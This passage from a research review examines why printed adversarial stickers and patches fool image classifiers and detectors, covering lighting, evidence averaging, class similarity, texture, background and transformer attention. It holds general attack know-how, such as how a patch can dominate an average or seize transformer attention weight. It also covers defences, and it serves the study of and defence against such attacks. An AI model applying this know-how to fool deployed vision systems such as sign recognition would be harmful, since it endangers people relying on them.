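P is a colour value in the digital patch and P′ is its value in the picture. α sets the contrast and β, which is not the cylinder's angle here, sets the brightness. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, black changes from 0 to 0.1 and white from 1 to 0.6, so the pattern loses half its contrast. The team checked the method against 44 pairs of photographs of real signs with and without printed patches.

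Leaving out this adjustment raised the attack's success rate by 23 percentage points on the detector YOLOF and by 14 on Faster R-CNN. Realistic lighting affected the success rate much more than a realistic viewing angle did. Randomly changing the colours while computing the patch didn't noticeably improve its success, so the attacker couldn't easily compensate for the lighting.

Zheng and colleagues tested their printed patches at five light levels and found that the patches became less effective as the light grew brighter. This doesn't contradict the road-sign result, because brighter light can wash out a print or make a person easier to detect. Testing people without patches at each light level would help to separate these explanations.

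Both results support lighting as a cause, but only for detectors. A classifier receives the same faded colours, so a sticker's success rate against it probably depends on lighting too, though we don't know how much. Lighting could plausibly explain the difference between signs and household objects, but this is untested, because the original trials give no separate results for the microwave or the mug under different lights.

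## How the classifier and its classes change a sticker's effect

Two classifiers can give different labels to the same picture of a sticker. They may combine evidence from different parts of the picture differently, choose between different classes, or rely on different cues. Researchers have studied each of these differences, but mostly with digital patches or faint changes to whole pictures. None of the experiments below compares a printed sticker on a road sign with one on a household object, so they can show which explanations are plausible but not how much each matters.

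### How a small sticker can outweigh the rest of the picture

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks called BagNets that process only small squares of a picture. A BagNet gives each square a score for every class, then averages the scores over the whole picture, ignoring where the squares lie. With squares 33 pixels wide, the correct class was among a BagNet's top five answers for 87.6% of ImageNet pictures, compared with about 93% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Small details are therefore enough to classify most of these pictures.

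Ordinary networks such as ResNet-50 also finish by averaging. As Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, explain, the network's score for class c is equivalent to:

$$s_c=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}e_{c,r}$$

Here R is the number of regions and e with the subscripts c and r is the evidence for class c in region r. Suppose a picture of a microwave has 64 regions and a sticker controls four of them. In each of the other 60, "microwave" leads "phone" by m. If the sticker gives "phone" a lead of a in each of its four regions, "phone" wins when:

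$$4a>60m,\qquad\text{so}\qquad a>15m$$

The sticker must therefore supply a lead of more than 45 per region when m is 3, but a lead of more than 15 is enough when m is 1. A sticker that controlled eight regions would need a lead of more than 7m in each, which is one reason larger stickers work better.

A single extreme value can distort an average. Xiang and colleagues found that patches produce extremely high scores for the wrong class in some regions. Their defence bases each region's score on a small part of the picture and discards regions with abnormally high scores.

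The example leaves out a real sticker's effect on regions it doesn't cover. Each region's evidence in ResNet-50 draws on an area 483 pixels wide, which is wider than a typical input picture, though the centre of that area counts most. A sticker can therefore reduce the true label's lead in uncovered regions too. If it cut m from 3 to 1 in the 60 uncovered regions, it would need a third as much evidence in the four it covers.

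### The true label's lead before the attack

According to this arithmetic, an object that the classifier barely recognises should be easier to attack than one with a large lead. Xiang and colleagues measured something close to that lead by computing ResNet-50's answer for each region separately, with and without a digital patch covering 3% of the picture. ImageNette is a subset of ImageNet with only 10 classes.

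| Dataset | Classes | Regions wrong, no patch | Regions wrong, with patch | Whole pictures wrong, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 59.9% | 84.4% | 99.9% |
| ImageNette | 10 | 15.3% | 56.4% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 27.0% | 67.0% | 95.5% |

Most regions of an ImageNette picture supported the correct label before the attack, but the patch still succeeded almost every time. It did slightly better on ImageNette than on CIFAR-10, where more regions already supported a wrong label. All three attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time, so a weaker patch might have produced a different ranking.

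Confidence is a poor way to compare the top label's lead across models. Doubling all the scores inside a network would raise its confidence in its top label, but it would also double the sticker's contribution, so the same sticker would still fool the network. So a classifier that is 95% sure of a stop sign isn't necessarily harder to fool than one that is 70% sure of a mug.

Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, tracked networks' confidence as the training set grew. Resistance to faint changes across the whole picture first fell, even as accuracy on clean pictures improved, and rose only once the training set was very large. By then the networks were so confident that their gradients had almost vanished. Near-zero gradients can make a gradient-based attack fail even when other attacks would work, although Sun and colleagues argue that the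 gain in resistance was real.

A small lead could therefore explain why one view of an object is easier to attack than another when the classifier is the same. Eykholt and colleagues didn't publish the model's confidence in the clean objects, so we can't test this explanation on the original microwave and mug.

### The number of classes

A longer list of classes should help an attacker who will accept any wrong label. That attacker needs only one wrong label to outscore the true one, and if the other scores stay the same, adding a class can narrow the gap between the true label and the highest-scoring wrong label but never widen it. Extra classes don't help an attacker who wants a specific label, such as "phone", because "phone" has to outscore them too.

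Several experiments that made faint changes to the whole picture support the first prediction. Sun and colleagues trained networks on growing subsets of the classes in three datasets and found that resistance to such changes fell as they added classes. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports the same for handwritten digits, even with the total number of training pictures fixed at 10,000, which matters because adding classes usually adds training data too.

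*Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (2020) describes a cleaner test that kept all the pictures but merged some of their labels into a single class called "other". The task was always to tell one particular class from the rest. Reducing the number of labels from ten to six made little difference, but reducing it to four or two made the network much more resistant. If the benefit mostly appears with so few labels, we can infer little from this test about the difference between 43 classes and 1,000.

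The results in *From Attack to Defense* (2024) are less consistent. One black-box attack needed stronger changes when there were fewer classes, but two other attacks needed smaller changes on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than on ImageNet, which has many more classes. The datasets' images also differ in size, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of image size from that of the number of classes.

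Results with patches give little support to the idea that the number of classes causes the gap between signs and objects. In the table above, going from 1,000 ImageNet classes to 10 lowered the error rate by less than one percentage point. Rao and colleagues also found their 10-class object dataset easier to attack than their 43-class sign dataset. *Vision Transformers* reports that patches also fooled four two-class models, which decided only whether a picture showed a person, with success rates between 40.04% and 99.97%.

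### Similar classes and the choice of target

Which other classes a classifier has seems to matter more than how many there are. In *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) measured how often networks still labelled each class correctly under attack. The networks had seen attacked pictures in training, and the attacks were faint changes to the whole picture instead of patches.

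On CIFAR-10, one such network still recognised 71.6% of cars under a standard attack but only 25.3% of cats. It averaged 66% on the four vehicle classes and 43% on the six animal classes. Cats were the easiest class to attack in all 20 combinations of attack and defence that the team lists, so the weakness isn't specific to one method. On ImageNet, the gap between the most and least resistant of 12 sampled classes reached about 80 percentage points.

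Most errors were between similar classes. Networks often labelled cats as dogs and dogs as cats, but almost never labelled a dog as a truck. Part of this pattern probably exists before any attack, because cats and dogs are harder to tell apart than dogs and trucks.

If stickers behave the same way, a mug should be easy to mislabel, since ImageNet also contains cups and pitchers. The mug's four targeted failures, all labelled "pitcher", fit this explanation. Road signs also vary, since a speed limit sign has similar classes and a stop sign doesn't. Whether signs or household objects rank as easier to attack could therefore depend on which sign and which object the researchers pick.

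An attack is harder when it must produce one particular wrong label, because the attacker can't use whichever wrong class is easiest to reach. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) measured this effect in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, using digital patches that covered only 0.5% of the picture. The patches fooled ResNet50 on 30.6% of pictures when any wrong label counted, but on only 7.4% when the target was a randomly chosen class.

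A target that shares details with the object should be easier to reach than a random one. Brendel and Bethge found that their networks often treated typewriter keys as evidence for a handheld computer. The buttons on a microwave might similarly count as evidence for "phone" even without a sticker, while a mug has no obvious feature in common with a cash machine. This could help explain why the microwave sticker did better than the mug sticker, but it is only a guess, because there were just two objects with one target each. A test would compute stickers for one mug with many targets, from "cup" to "volcano", and compare their success rates.

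Similarity between classes is well supported as a cause of untargeted errors under faint changes. For targeted stickers it remains a plausible cause.

### Variety within a class

Road signs may be harder to attack than household objects because each class of sign has one fixed design. No published experiment appears to test this explanation with patches.

The closest evidence comes from Sun and colleagues' work on training data. They used MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothes) and CIFAR-10 (photographed objects), which have 10 classes each. Resistance began to improve with the smallest training set for the digits, a larger one for the clothes, and a still larger one for the photographs. This fits the idea that varied classes need more examples, but the datasets also differ in colour, picture size and background.

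Variety is a plausible but untested explanation of the gap between signs and objects. Researchers could test it by training two networks to recognise microwaves, mugs and kettles, one on a single make of each object and the other on hundreds of makes, with the same total number of pictures. If the first network resisted stickers better on the makes it was trained on, variety would be a cause.

### Texture and local shape

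A small sticker can't change a microwave's outline but can add any surface pattern, so it should work best on a classifier that relies on surface detail. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether classifiers rely on texture by making 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat with elephant skin.

Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while ResNet-50 chose the texture 77.9% of the time and VGG-16 82.8%. To test whether the networks' preference for texture was fixed, the team replaced the textures in ImageNet with those of random paintings and trained a new ResNet-50 on the result. It chose the shape 81% of the time, compared with 22% for the original ResNet-50, so the preference came largely from the training pictures.

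In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues dispute the original finding. They point out that the misleading texture in the mixed pictures covered the background as well as the object. A cue that fills the whole picture has a large advantage in a network that averages over regions. The textures also contained pieces of shape, such as parts of an outline.

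Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut pictures into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt overall shape, then used a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. To reduce texture, they smoothed surfaces. The table gives accuracy as a share of each model's accuracy on the original pictures.

| Viewer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced |
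|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% |
| DeiT, a vision transformer | 93.8% | 73.0% | 92.6% |
| CLIP's vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% |

The basic ResNet-50 depended far more on local shape than on texture. This method has weaknesses too, since shuffling adds artificial edges and smoothing leaves some texture behind. But the studies' disagreement matters less for stickers, because a printed pattern can contain both textures and small shapes. According to both studies, details small enough to fit on a sticker can influence older networks.

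Models that rely less on local detail don't necessarily resist stickers. In Burgert and colleagues' test, DeiT was less affected by disrupted local shape than either ResNet-50. But Gu and colleagues found that a single patch fooled a smaller DeiT about twice as often as a ResNet50 trained in the same way. CLIP comes closest to people in the table, but a handwritten word can still change its answer.

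Reliance on local detail is therefore a good explanation of how a small sticker can work at all, but it isn't known whether it makes household objects easier to attack than signs. Burgert and colleagues found that the most important cue changes with the training data. Networks for satellite and aerial pictures depended more on texture, and those for medical pictures depended more on colour. They didn't test a road-sign classifier.

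### Background

A classifier may also recognise a microwave partly from the kitchen around it. In the 64-region example, if 30 of the 60 uncovered regions show the microwave and favour "microwave" by 3 each, and the other 30 show the kitchen and favour it by 1 each, the sticker must favour "phone" by more than 30 in each region it covers. If the background were a desk that favoured "phone" by 1 per region, the sticker would have to favour "phone" by only a little more than 15 per region.

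In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured how much classifiers rely on backgrounds by cutting objects out of ImageNet pictures and pasting them onto other backgrounds. They grouped the pictures into nine broad classes, mostly animals. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 labelled 82.3% of the objects correctly when the new background came from the same class and 76.3% when it came from a random class. Across the ImageNet-trained models, the gap ranged from 6 to 14 percentage points.

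The effect is much larger when someone chooses the background to cause an error. For 87.5% of the objects, the team found a background that made a standard model give the background's class instead of the object's. One insect background worked on 52% of the objects that weren't insects. This shows that an attack can succeed through the surroundings, without a sticker or a computed pattern.

*How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) similarly reports that recognition declines steadily as the semantic distance between an object and its background grows. As a control, it includes objects on plain black, plain white and random-noise backgrounds, which separates recognition of the object itself from recognition aided by the scene.

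Models trained only on backgrounds from the nine-class dataset still labelled 40% to 50% of pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Background should matter less for road signs, because researchers usually crop them tightly. Reliance on background could therefore help explain why a corner patch did much more damage on CIFAR-10 than on signs.

A more detailed class list doesn't seem to stop models from relying on backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues found that ImageNet-trained models relied on backgrounds less than models trained on the nine broad classes, but neither the finer classes nor the larger dataset explained the difference. The evidence that backgrounds change labels is strong. They probably also change a sticker's success rate, but this hasn't been measured. Whether they raise or lower it would depend on whether the scene suggests the object's true class or the attack's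 target class.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

The classifiers in the RP2 trials were all convolutional networks, which apply small filters across a picture. Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which cut it into squares, typically 16 pixels wide, and let every square draw information from the others. Instead of counting all squares equally, a transformer calculates how much weight each one gets:

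$$\alpha_j=\frac{\exp(Z_j/T)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(Z_k/T)}$$

Z is a square's relevance score, N is the number of squares and T is normally 1. If 196 squares are equally relevant, each gets about 0.5% of the weight. If a patch raised one square's score to 8 while the rest stayed at 0, that square would get 94% of the weight. An attacker can therefore make a patch more influential by raising its weight as well as its evidence for the wrong class.

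Gu and colleagues tested whether this makes transformers more vulnerable. They trained DeiT models and ResNets of similar size with the same settings, then attacked pictures that both models in a pair had labelled correctly. Each patch replaced one 16-by-16-pixel square, or 0.5% of the picture. The table shows how often the attack caused a wrong label.

| Model | One patch | Two patches | Four patches |
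|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 30.6% | 59.3% | 87.2% |
| DeiT-small | 61.5% | 95.4% | 100% |
| ResNet18 | 39.4% | 73.8% | 96.1% |
| DeiT-tiny | 63.3% | 95.8% | 100% |

The transformers did better than the ResNets when the squares contained ordinary blur or noise, because they gave the damaged squares less weight. When the squares contained computed patches, the same weighting mechanism helped the attacker. Raising T spreads the weight more evenly, which made DeiT more resistant with little loss of accuracy. In the example above, setting T to 2 would cut the patch's weight from 94% to 22%.

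A patch's position also mattered less for the transformers. Patches fooled ResNets most often when placed near the centre of the picture, even when the object was in a corner, but fooled DeiT about equally often wherever they were placed. If printed stickers behave similarly, placing one beside an object may work better on a transformer than on a ResNet.

These results don't carry over directly to a printed sticker. The program computed each patch for one picture and one position, aligned exactly with one of the squares into which a transformer divides the picture. Moving a finished patch by a single pixel reduced its success rate on DeiT-small to about 0.3%. Patches computed for random positions that didn't line up with the squares succeeded 47.9% of the time, still above ResNet50's 30.6%. Printed patches fooled a vision transformer in *AdvScene*, but that trial didn't test a matching convolutional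 network.

Other comparisons disagree about the ranking:

- *Patch-Fool* (2022) also reports that transformers are more vulnerable to its patch attack, but the ranking depends on how strong the changes are and how many pixels they affect.
- *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) summarises a 2021 comparison by Bai and colleagues, in which similar training made the two families equally resistant, including to texture patches.
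- *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) reports that two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-Tiny, held up better than convolutional networks when pictures contained both a patch and ordinary noise.

Some of the disagreement may come from treating all transformers alike. Gu and colleagues found that Swin, a transformer that compares squares only within local areas, was about as resistant as convolutional networks. The model used to compute a patch matters too. The review *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) reports that attacks don't transfer easily between transformers and convolutional networks, so a patch made on a convolutional network could make transformers look safer than they are. It also notes that early claims of transformer robustness often compared large, heavily trained transformers with smaller convolutional networks.

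Training can matter as much as architecture. *Vision Transformers* tested two versions of the same Google model with different pre-training, and the patches succeeded 40.04% of the time on one and 66.40% on the other. The patches fooled DINOv3, the newest of the four models, 65.17% of the time and an older DINO model almost every time. A small design choice can also have a large effect. When Gu and colleagues added a second normalisation technique to a ResNet18, its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures stayed at about 94%, but the patch's success rate rose from 51.3% to 71.1%.

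Training against patches makes an even larger difference. Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, kept a collection of 1,000 patches and updated them as the network learned, so that the attacks stayed strong. On a small-picture version of ImageNet, universal patches covering about 14% of the picture cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 55% to 2%. The network trained against patches was still 53% accurate under attack, and its accuracy on clean pictures was slightly higher than the ordinary network's.

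Architecture therefore does cause differences between classifiers, but neither convolutional networks nor transformers are consistently safer. Eykholt and colleagues used no transformers, so the difference between the two families can't explain the original results. Their networks did differ in depth, input size and training, any of which could have affected how well the stickers worked. Training against patches can also help systems other than general classifiers. With Metzen and colleagues' method, a traffic-light detector had an average precision of 0.38 under attack, compared with 0.09 after ordinary training.
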